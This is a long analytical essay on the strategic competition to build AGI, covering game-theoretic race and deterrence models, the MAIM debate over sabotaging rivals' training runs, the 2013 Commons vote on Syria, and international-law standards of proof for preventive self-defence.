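The country that waits gets none of the prize but suffers the disaster anyway. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a government compares them, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I / π, however large the disaster. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because each side deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so.

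If I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, racing begins once the prize is worth 20, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 120. At a prize of 80, the first to deploy expects to lose 20 and the other expects to lose 50, so each would rather be first. If D doubles to 200, the upper threshold rises to 220 while the lower one stays at 20, so a worse potential disaster widens the suicide region.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike normally survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the less willing it is to attack. In an AI race, a country cannot escape the disaster by refraining, because its rival may still cause it.

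The result depends on Tan's stated assumption that the rival will go ahead whatever the other side does. If both countries could reliably wait, each would get zero, which is better than −20 or −50. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon let the countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can influence whether its opponents race. Tan's model is most convincing late in a race, when the participants no longer believe that anyone will hold back.

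A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to deploy first. If Arland thinks its own AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and Belmark's only 40 percent, it gains 20 just by keeping Belmark from going first. That gain exceeds the whole cost of deployment in the example, so Arland would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. Belmark may also think its own AGI is the safer one, and they cannot both be right.

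Tan does not include attacking the rival as an option, but one can add it. Suppose the prize is 80, Arland can bomb Belmark's project at a cost of 10, and nobody deploys AGI if the strike works. If the strike has a 50% chance of working, Arland expects to lose 35, compared with 20 from racing. At 90%, it expects to lose 15, and bombing becomes its best choice. Arland therefore has little reason to switch from racing to bombing unless a strike is reliable, in which case Belmark has good reason to fear one.

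Better information has mixed effects in this model. If Arland can confirm that Belmark is years away, it can take its time over safety. If Belmark learns that Arland is about to finish, it may rush out an unsafe system. Debs and Monteiro find that better detection brings peace, because a state that sees its rival arming may attack, and the fear of attack keeps the rival from arming. That result holds less well near the end of an AI race, because the laggard in Tan's model responds to what it learns by deploying, and nothing in the model deters it from doing so.

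### How two cautious rivals can come to attack

Once Arland considers a preventive strike on Belmark's data centres, Belmark has a reason to pre-empt it by destroying Arland's aircraft and missiles. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead to war between governments that would both prefer peace.

Suppose that a country loses 10 if it attacks first and 30 if it waits and is then attacked. A government that cares only about these losses should attack once it thinks the chance that the other side is about to attack is above one third. Neither Arland nor Belmark knows how aggressive or nervous the other's leaders are. Arland thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Belmark's leaders will attack whatever happens. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they are anxious enough to attack if they see more than a 5 percent risk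 of being attacked, a 20 percent chance that their threshold is 25 percent, and a 50 percent chance that it is one third, the same as for Arland's own leaders. Belmark thinks the same about Arland.

At first the risk of attack seems to be only 10 percent, but that is enough to make the most anxious leaders attack, which raises the risk to 30 percent. At 30 percent the next group attacks too, which raises it to 50 percent. At that level Arland's calm leaders should also attack, and Belmark's calm leaders reach the same conclusion. If something had reassured only the most anxious group, the risk would have stayed at 10 percent and nobody else would have attacked.

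Ambiguous intelligence contributes to this process. If Belmark moves air defences to its data centres and sends the night staff home, it may be expecting an attack, or it may be preparing one and expecting retaliation. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave a country unaware that its forces were already compromised, so both sides could enter a war expecting to do well. They also note that fear of a disarming first strike could make governments quick to attack even if AI never made such a strike possible.

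In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of RAND analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating risks to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control. Tan, however, finds that shared risk does not slow the race. The results differ largely because the rival in Tan's model will deploy anyway, while both sides can hold back in Root's.

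These arguments about incentives do not show that war is likely. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND judge the absolute probability of such a war to be low. They think an attack is relatively more likely from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. Under the break-even formula, one reason may be that a state with AGI already knows that it works, and may have weapons that reduce its losses from a strike and make success more likely. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. They think that might change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

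Much of this reassurance assumes that the two countries start at peace. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If Arland and Belmark were already bombing each other's airfields, Arland might lose 1 more unit by bombing a data centre too, instead of 10. The break-even probability would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent, and the analysts' doubts about what the chips were doing would hardly matter.

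## Why doubtful evidence makes the threat less believable

Arland would prefer never to bomb anything. It threatens Belmark so that Belmark will give up the dangerous run, and whether Belmark does so depends on what it believes about Arland.

### The gap between two probabilities

Suppose a dangerous run would be worth G more to Belmark than a harmless one, and a strike would do Belmark harm H. Belmark thinks that Arland will strike a dangerous run with probability q₁ and a harmless one with probability q₀. Choosing the dangerous run is then worth G − q₁ × H, and choosing the harmless one is worth −q₀ × H. Belmark will give up the dangerous run only if

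G < (q₁ − q₀) × H

With H = 100, q₁ = 0.4 and q₀ = 0.3, the threat deters only gains below 10, because Belmark would face a 30 percent chance of a strike even if it behaved well, compared with 40 percent if it didn't. If Belmark thought the chance of a mistaken strike was only 0.05, the same threat would deter gains below 35. To get that result with a fiercer threat, Arland would have to raise q₁ to 0.65 while leaving q₀ at 0.3. In general deterrence terms, q₁ measures credibility and 1 − q₀ measures assurance. A reputation for recklessness raises q₁ and q₀ together, so it adds no deterrence.

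Belmark may doubt that Arland is willing to act on an alarm, and also that Arland's alarms are any good. These two doubts have very different effects. In this table, H is again 100.

| Arland's evidence | Alarm if run is dangerous | Alarm if run is harmless | Arland acts on an alarm | q₁ | q₀ | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 5% | Always | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90 |
| Good | 95% | 5% | Half the time | 0.475 | 0.025 | 45 |
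| Poor | 60% | 40% | Always | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Poor | 60% | 40% | Half the time | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 |

An irresolute Arland with good evidence deters more than a determined one with poor evidence.

Poor evidence also makes a government less willing to act. Suppose again that 5 percent of runs are dangerous and that Arland should strike only above a 20 percent probability. With the good evidence, an alarm raises the probability to 50 percent, and a strike is worthwhile. With the poor evidence, an alarm raises it only to about 7 percent, so a sensible government would ignore the alarm. Belmark can do the same calculation, so it has little reason to believe the threat in the third row.

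If Belmark's developers take advantage of this, dangerous runs become more common and Arland has more reason to act on an alarm. With the poor evidence, it has reason to act only once one run in seven is dangerous, compared with one in 77 with the good evidence.

### Deterrence with imperfect attribution

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) analyse the same problem for cyberattacks in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. In their game, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to attack a defender. The defender then relies on a signal that may point to the wrong culprit, indicate an attack when there was none, or miss a real one. It gains something by retaliating against the guilty party and loses something by retaliating against an innocent one. They prove that an attacker attacks when its gain, divided by the harm it would suffer from retaliation, exceeds the amount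 by which attacking raises the chance of retaliation. The inequality above has the same form, with a dangerous run in place of the cyberattack and a strike in place of the retaliation.

They also prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. A state that behaves well is then safer, and the defender is more willing to act on each remaining alarm because it is more convincing.

Surprisingly, better evidence can weaken deterrence. The original example has one attacker and is easy to adapt to AI training runs. Belmark's gain from a dangerous run is a third of the harm a strike would do, and Arland will strike only if it is at least 50 percent sure the run is dangerous. Arland receives an alarm after three quarters of dangerous runs and a quarter of harmless ones. In equilibrium, Belmark chooses the dangerous run a quarter of the time, and Arland strikes after two thirds of alarms.

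Now suppose Arland recruits an engineer at the Belmark firm who can supply proof for a quarter of all dangerous runs, all of which would previously have set off an ordinary alarm. When an ordinary alarm comes without proof from the engineer, Arland's ministers reason that a real danger might well have produced proof. They now act on only one ordinary alarm in three, and Belmark chooses the dangerous run a third of the time. The results over 72 runs are as follows.

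| | Before the informant | With the informant |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 18 | 24 |
| Dangerous runs that escape a strike | 9 | 14 |
| Harmless runs that Arland strikes | 9 | 4 |

The informant helps if Arland mainly wants to avoid bombing harmless sites, but leaves Arland worse off if it mainly fears the dangerous models. He can hurt Arland only if Belmark knows that Arland's evidence has improved.

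A defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond, and Baliga and colleagues show that every attacker then attacks less often. In the example, Arland could end the dangerous runs by committing to act on slightly more than one ordinary alarm in three. But every alarm would then be false, and Arland would have to bomb about one harmless site in twelve to keep its word. A government might conceivably do this with minor cyberattacks, but it is hard to imagine one doing it with missiles. The best policy is to promise retaliation only in some cases. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a short piece for policymakers, Baliga and colleagues recommend retaliating aggressively when the source of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

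Their results on weapons pose a problem for the idea of threatening training runs with sabotage first and bombs later. In their game, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a doubtful defender will sometimes use the milder weapon instead of the harsher one. If missiles would do Belmark 100 units of harm and the gap between q₁ and q₀ is 0.2, they deter gains below 20. If Arland switches to sabotage that does 10 units of harm, it deters gains of no more than 6, even with a gap of 0.6. Sabotage adds to deterrence only where Arland would otherwise have done nothing, although this may well be the usual case if Belmark has nuclear weapons.

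When there are several suspects, the most notorious one draws suspicion away from the others. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Russian hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses because North Korea was already under suspicion. Similarly, if Arland learns that somebody in Belmark is building a dangerous model and immediately suspects the army's favourite laboratory, the other laboratories could take more risks.

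Baliga and colleagues assume in their game that the defender will want to retaliate once it knows who is guilty, but a government with proof against a nuclear-armed state may still decide not to strike.

### How the target learns of the doubt

Belmark knows what its own site looks like from above and which clues it has left or removed, so it can guess fairly well what Arland has seen. It can also deliberately add to the doubt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe how the United States could resist threats by promising massive retaliation, strengthening the defences around its AI projects and making it hard for rivals to judge their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without clear rules.

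A leader who threatens to strike a nuclear power also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders planning to sabotage an American run might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. An American government would know this and might decide that Beijing was bluffing. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

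Allies and legislatures ask for proof, usually in public. A government that needs foreign bases or support for sanctions has to show its evidence to outsiders, often without the most sensitive parts. Open debate also reveals how far preparations have got. Chinese newspapers, for example, reported Jacob Stokes's call for American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify strikes. A reader in Beijing could take this as a warning, but could also infer that Washington had not yet decided what would count as enough evidence.

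### The Commons vote on Syria, 2013

On 21 August 2013 a nerve agent killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Barack Obama had warned the year before that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and the American and British governments prepared to strike the Syrian regime. David Cameron, the British prime minister, recalled Parliament for a debate on 29 August.

His evidence was much better than anything a state is likely to have about a foreign training run. In *Syria* (2013), a letter published that day, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the regime was responsible. The committee had high confidence in all its findings except the regime's precise motive. It reported at least 350 deaths, 14 earlier chemical attacks by the regime, and no credible sign that the opposition had such weapons. It described its secret intelligence on responsibility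 for this attack as limited but growing. In its *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), the White House also expressed high confidence that the regime was responsible.

Cameron told MPs that the case did not depend on particular pieces of secret intelligence and that Syria was not like Iraq. Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), which reproduces the official record, also quotes him admitting that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. He said he had warned Obama that Britain would need to take extra steps because of this. His motion therefore promised to wait for the UN inspectors' report and hold a second vote before any British attack.

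The opposition Labour Party's amendment made military action conditional on "compelling evidence" that the regime was responsible, according to New Statesman (2013). Another extract in Parallel Parliament shows that when an MP asked Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, whether the committee's evidence was compelling, he answered that it was important but that more was needed. MPs rejected the amendment by 332 votes to 220 and then the government's motion by 285 to 272, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Cameron accepted that Britain would not take part in military action.

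A news report carried by KSL, an American broadcaster, blamed the defeat partly on the public's feeling that faulty intelligence had misled it over Iraq. Cameron's account supports this, since he had changed his procedure because of Iraq before the vote. But MPs also asked in the debate whether an attack would be legal, whether it would stop the regime from using gas again, and why Britain should act when Syria's neighbours did not. Iraq does not explain all of these objections, and nobody can say how the vote would have gone if the 2003 estimate had been right.

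The published evidence also disappointed people who agreed with the conclusion. In *Disappointing Syria Documents* (2013), a writer on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk thought a Syrian unit had probably used the weapons and supported a limited strike, but found that the American and British papers did not make the public case that a democracy needs. The White House said it was withholding some intelligence to protect its sources. A target judges its danger partly from the public case, so a government with strong secret evidence can still seem unsure.

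Two days after the vote, Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval. The Centre for European Reform's *The Commons vote on Syria* discusses whether Cameron's defeat pushed him to do this but doesn't settle the question. Congress never held a full vote, because in September Syria agreed to a Russian and American plan to give up its chemical weapons. Over the following year, inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Assad apparently took the threat seriously even after watching the two governments struggle to get support for it. But he had not given up everything, and in April 2017 his forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

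Past errors do not always restrain leaders. Donald Trump ordered a cruise missile strike on a Syrian airbase three days after the 2017 attack. In April 2018 Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, joined the United States and France in another strike without first asking the Commons. In June 2025 Trump bombed Iran after publicly dismissing his intelligence director's judgement. Obama had opposed the Iraq war but still supported a strike in 2013, as Cameron reminded the House.

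These cases suggest that the effect of Iraq depended on who was in office and whether that person felt obliged to ask anyone else. A target can't know who will be in office when a crisis comes, so it should not assume that q₁ is zero. But neither Syria nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The evidence in 2013 also concerned an attack that had already happened, and it included hospitals full of victims and at least 95 videos. A state that threatens a training run would be asking its parliament to risk far more on the basis of a forecast.

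### The dispute over observing a rival's progress

MAIM requires rivals to watch each other's AI projects. In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that its proponents underrate how hard this is. He identified four problems:

- **What to watch.** Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest things to see, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. A state that watches only hardware might mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when its rival was planning a national cloud service, or it might miss a powerful new design completely.
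- **Speed.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign agencies had a clear picture.
- **Dispersal.** At least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, many of them at several sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that AI-assisted verification will help once development needs less centralisation, but Arnold objects that those tools don't exist yet.
- **The spying itself.** Agents who look for signs of superintelligence can also steal the means to build it, so a state may treat monitoring as an attack. It may also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

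Arnold thinks Washington can learn less about Chinese AI work than Beijing can learn about American AI work. American companies' security is lax, while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese firms publish many of their models, which partly offsets Washington's disadvantage. If Arnold is right, the American threat that Stokes wants Washington to consider would rest on weaker evidence than a Chinese threat against American runs.

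The first and third problems reduce the gap between q₁ and q₀, because a state that watches the wrong things will miss some dangerous runs and raise alarms about harmless ones. The second mostly lowers q₁. The fourth can also raise q₀, if a harmless developer expels foreign agents for ordinary commercial reasons and the agents' government takes this as a sign of guilt.

Other critics say that even a state that could see a rival's AI progress clearly would not know when to act. According to Wildeford and Delaney, a nuclear launch is an unmistakable event, but AI progress has no equivalent. A country could get around a rival's limits by "salami slicing", or advancing in steps too small to provoke a response. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Delaney estimated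 a probability for each link in MAIM's logic, assuming the previous links held. He put the chance that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 percent, the chance that China then uses enough sabotage to delay American development by at least six months at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States then backs down at 60 percent. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. The figures are personal guesses, but they illustrate that several fairly likely steps can be unlikely to all happen.

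Rehman and colleagues also question whether a strike would hurt enough to deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is struck. H in the inequality would therefore be close to zero, and a state would lose almost nothing by trying. This problem is smaller when the attempt itself is expensive, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, but a firm that sells its models may recover the cost before anyone strikes.

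In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but argue that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, agreed warnings and verification. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which had published Arnold's criticism a month earlier.) This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an unregulated race would be safer. But it doesn't make a threat based on poor evidence more effective, because Belmark weighs the threat the same way whether or not MAIM caused the uncertainty.

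They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can trace the saboteur. But a state that doesn't recognise sabotage may underestimate that risk. Baliga and colleagues recall that when the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for more than a year. An owner who mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault learns nothing about q₁. Ordinary faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 every few hours, so sabotage of a training run could easily pass for one of them.

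On the damage from being struck, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined state. If other states threaten to sabotage the riskiest methods, a racing state may choose safer ones or move money from research to defences. They add that a rival which hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, despite repeated warnings, will have confirmed its hostile intentions. This inference is weak because a harmless firm that fears a mistaken strike also has good reason to harden its sites. If 80 percent of dangerous projects and 60 percent of harmless ones did so, seeing a project harden its sites would raise the probability that it was dangerous from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

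### Deterrence through the target's own uncertainty

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. NATO has not specified what would make it shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never do so.

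They are right that a target can be deterred by a response it is unsure of. In the table of good and poor evidence, Arland still deterred gains of up to 45 when it acted on only half of its good alarms. But in both their examples, the doubt is almost entirely about the response. NATO's radar operators can see the aircraft, and Russia knows that they can. Everyone would notice a blackout, even if it took time to find out who caused it. With a training run, the threatening state is also unsure of the facts, and that kind of doubt leaves a state that behaves well nearly as exposed as one that doesn't.

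Uncertainty about the red line deters only if the risk of a strike rises as the target goes further. If Belmark thinks a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has a 5 percent chance of provoking Arland and one of 10²⁷ a 50 percent chance, it has a reason to stay small even though it doesn't know where the line is. If it thinks the chance is about 30 percent for any large campus, a smaller run is no safer, so it may as well train the bigger model. A vague threat tied to something Arland can roughly measure therefore works better than a vague threat against "dangerous AI".

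The target must also be able to tell whether its own project is dangerous. Developers do not fully know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so Belmark cannot be sure of choosing a harmless run. Suppose it can only choose between a small run with a 10 percent chance of producing a dangerous model and a large run with a 30 percent chance. Arland strikes 60 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. If Belmark could choose directly between a dangerous project and a harmless one, the dangerous project would raise its chance of being struck by 50 percentage points. Choosing the large run over the small one raises that chance by only 10 points, from 15 percent to 25 percent.

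For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred red line is better than a general ban on dangerous models. They would threaten a state that starts an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. A developer knows whether it has handed its research over to AI, and it can decide not to. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, objects that the recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, it would take months or years to reach superintelligence.

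Outsiders may struggle to recognise when a company moves from AI that helps its researchers to AI that replaces them, even if they predicted the timing correctly. The company might not buy any extra chips, and the shift would probably be gradual. Even with inside evidence, Anthropic's staff and outside experts disagreed about whether its models had passed the company's early warning threshold, and a foreign agency would have less evidence. Verification could provide more, if the developer's government allowed it.

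In Karl Mueller's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. This can favour the threatening state, because an anxious government may overestimate how much its rival knows. But Arland would risk war only if it thought that superintelligence would let Belmark dominate it. If Belmark thinks so too, it expects an enormous gain from finishing first, which makes it harder to deter. At G = 500 and H = 100, even perfect evidence and a strike that was certain to come would not satisfy the inequality, unless the strike also reliably ended the project.

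A doubtful threat is therefore most likely to influence a commercial developer with a modest gain at stake, or a government that has not yet decided how much it wants superintelligence. It is least likely to stop a government that has decided its survival depends on building superintelligence first.

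## What the law and just war theory require as proof

Suppose Arland's analysts conclude that the Belmark firm's coding assistant has a 20 percent chance of being able to break into a power grid. With the losses used earlier, a strike breaks even at that probability, so the expected-cost rule would let Arland's ministers go either way. Their lawyers would be much more cautious, because the run is unfinished and nobody has evidence that Belmark's government plans to attack anyone. Lawyers and moral philosophers have several standards for such a case, which differ in how sure a state must be and what it must be sure of.

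### Armed attack and imminence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that a state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use. A government that threatens force only to deter a training run therefore needs the same legal grounds as one that intends to bomb it.

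Training a model is not an armed attack, so a literal reader of Article 51 would reject Arland's case whether the probability was 20 percent or 100. Many governments read the article more loosely and accept a right to stop an attack that is about to happen. They trace this right to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned it in 1837. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) recounts that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, accepted self-defence before an attack only in circumstances that were "instant, overwhelming" and left "no moment for deliberation". He also required that the state have no other means, which Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) interprets to mean that peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy,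 must be unavailable or exhausted.

Webster's test is about timing, but it implies considerable certainty, since an attack that is moments away has usually left plain signs. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, a state that acts in anticipatory self-defence must be virtually certain that the attack will happen, and of its time, place and author. Preventive self-defence requires no such certainty, which is one reason most governments and lawyers reject it.

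The United States took the stricter view in 1981, when it joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Just Security quotes the US argument that nobody had shown that Iraq was planning an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state was not a sufficient basis for force. On that reasoning, Arland's case against the Belmark run would fail even if its analysts were certain that the model would be dangerous.

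In September 2002, as war with Iraq approached, the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that loosened the *Caroline* test. The administration proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without visible preparation. It argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of the attack. This is close to a verbal version of the break-even formula, but the strategy set no minimum probability.

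Few other governments accepted the doctrine. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly a year later that until then, states had needed the legitimacy that only the UN could give to use force against threats other than an actual attack. Even the United States did not use the doctrine as its legal case for invading Iraq, and argued instead that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. Under that argument, Washington did not have to prove that Iraq's weapons existed, because the ceasefire resolution obliged Iraq to account for them and gaps in its records counted against it.

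### How the International Court treats evidence

When a state claims self-defence before the ICJ, it has to prove the facts it relies on. How well it has to prove them is much less clear. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, describes four standards that international courts have used at one time or another:

- **Prima facie:** the evidence points towards the claim.
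- **Preponderance:** the claim is more likely than not.
- **Clear and convincing:** the claim is substantially more likely than not.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** the claim is virtually indisputable.

Lawyers dislike putting numbers on standards of proof. American judges who have done so in surveys tend to choose about 75 percent for "clear and convincing" and 90 percent or more for "beyond reasonable doubt". A 20 percent chance might count as prima facie evidence at most.

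In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States said it was helping to defend El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The judges accepted that some weapons had passed through Nicaragua up to early 1981. They found the evidence "insufficient" to show that the traffic had continued on any significant scale afterwards, or that Nicaragua's government was responsible for it at any time. As Green points out, the judges called evidence insufficient several times without saying how much would have been enough.

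The *Oil Platforms* case concerned American attacks in October 1987 and April 1988 that destroyed three Iranian offshore oil complexes (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*, 2018). The United States said it was responding to a missile that had hit a tanker, the *Sea Isle City*, near Kuwait, and to a mine that had damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. To show that Iran had fired the missile, it offered satellite pictures, which the judges thought were not clear enough, and a statement made ten years later by a Kuwaiti officer who had not seen the launch. To show that the mine was Iranian, it offered evidence that other mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching known Iranian mines. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They held that the United States had not proved that it acted in self-defence,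 but they rejected Iran's claim under a trade treaty for other reasons.

An intelligence agency would be glad to have evidence as good as those serial numbers about a foreign training run. Rosalyn Higgins, one of the judges, agreed with the result but objected in her *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (2003) that the judgment put the burden of proof on the United States without saying what standard that proof had to meet. In a passage that Green quotes, she found general agreement only that graver charges call for more confidence in the evidence.

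Later cases have not settled the matter. Green thinks a consistent standard was beginning to emerge from the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms judgments, until the court contradicted it in several passages of a 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in Congo. In 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia, the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence. A Lund University thesis by Bills finds that they use such strict wording for grave allegations and the looser "sufficient" elsewhere. A government that claims self-defence is accusing another state of an armed attack, which is a grave allegation and suggests a high standard. But it is also asking permission to protect its own people, which suggests a lower one.

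The rules of the International Court of Justice let judges weigh evidence as they see fit, and their legal training differs. Common-law judges apply named thresholds, while many continental judges ask whether the evidence has convinced them. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) defends this flexibility as consistent with general principles of procedure. The court also hears few cases about force, because it can judge only states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Governments that expect to use force have little reason to agree on a standard they would have to meet. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American lawyer, has argued for requiring "clear and convincing" evidence. That would be a sensible standard, but no treaty or judgment has adopted it for self-defence.

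These cases concerned attacks that had already happened, and the judges in the Nicaragua case expressly left open whether a state may respond to an imminent one. The court came closest to the problem of a future danger in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam project, which Hungary had abandoned because it feared for its drinking water. The judges said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was no less "certain and inevitable" for being far off. They were discussing a different legal excuse, which does not permit one state to attack another. Still, their reasoning suggests that a state that wants to act long before the harm arrives will need to be more certain that it is coming.

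### Waxman's test of reasonableness

Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia and a former official in the Bush administration, thinks demands for near-certainty do not fit the hardest cases. In 1962 the American ambassador could show the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Waxman (2012), in *Iran, Military Strikes, and the Limits of WMD Intelligence*, expects the evidence in future crises to look more like Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq, with many circumstantial clues that together make a conclusion likely but far from certain.

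Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, takes a middle position between two schools. The traditional school holds that only the Security Council can authorise force against a state that may have weapons of mass destruction, unless an attack is imminent. The unilateralist school gives each state a broader right to decide for itself. Waxman would allow a narrow exception to the need for Council approval when force is reasonably necessary by an objective standard. The evidence would have to persuade a reasonable outsider, so a leader's sincere fear would not be enough. Waxman does not name a required probability, and he argues that any standard, and any presumption about missing evidence, reflects a policy choice about which risks to accept.

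Waxman's standard applies to a state's capability, but he has since made clear that having or seeking weapons is not enough. The attacker also needs grounds for thinking the other state intends harm. Arland has no such grounds in the case of the Belmark firm, so it would fail his test at 20 percent and probably at 80.

Critics ask who would apply the test. A jury can decide whether a frightened householder acted reasonably because it hears the evidence and can convict him if he did not. When one state attacks another, most of the evidence is secret and usually no court has jurisdiction, so the attacker's own lawyers decide whether it acted reasonably. The test must also be open to every state, or it is only a privilege of strong ones. China could then apply it to American training runs, and might have a better case than Washington because the American companies are ahead.

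A more practical worry is that reasonable judges might have approved the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, because Jervis thought its main conclusion was the most plausible one on the evidence then available. A defender of Waxman's test can answer that reasonableness includes taking care. Analysts who never compared the aluminium tubes with the rocket Iraq had declared did not take reasonable care, whatever one thinks of their conclusion. The test would work better if outsiders could ask about such comparisons before a war, but that is when governments are least willing to answer.

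### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, argues that preventive war can be justified only under rules that protect weak countries from unjustified attacks and still allow action against serious dangers. Under their proposal, a government that wanted to strike would first have to agree to be held accountable and present its evidence to other states. After the war, an impartial body would examine what the attackers had found and penalize them if their case had been false. States that had opposed an attack that proved justified would also have to answer for their opposition, which would discourage them from blocking every proposed attack.

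This scheme sets no fixed standard of proof, but penalties can create one. In the main example of the break-even formula, Arland should strike if the chance of danger is above 20 percent. Suppose it faced a penalty of 30, three times the cost of the strike, for hitting a harmless target. The break-even probability would rise to 50 percent, so Arland would strike only if the run was more likely than not to be dangerous. If reviewers could expose only half of all mistaken strikes, the expected penalty would fall to 15 and the threshold to about 38 percent.

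Reviewers of an attack on a data centre would lack the access that the Iraq Survey Group had. At best, they might obtain a saved copy of the partly trained model, finish the training under guard and test the result. This could clear an innocent firm, but if the attackers had been right, the reviewers would have built the model that the attack was meant to prevent.

Past attackers have rarely faced any review. In 1981 the Security Council said Iraq was entitled to redress for Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, but Israel never paid. The owner of the al-Shifa factory sued the United States for bombing it, and in 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case, ruling that judges could not second-guess a president's decision to strike.

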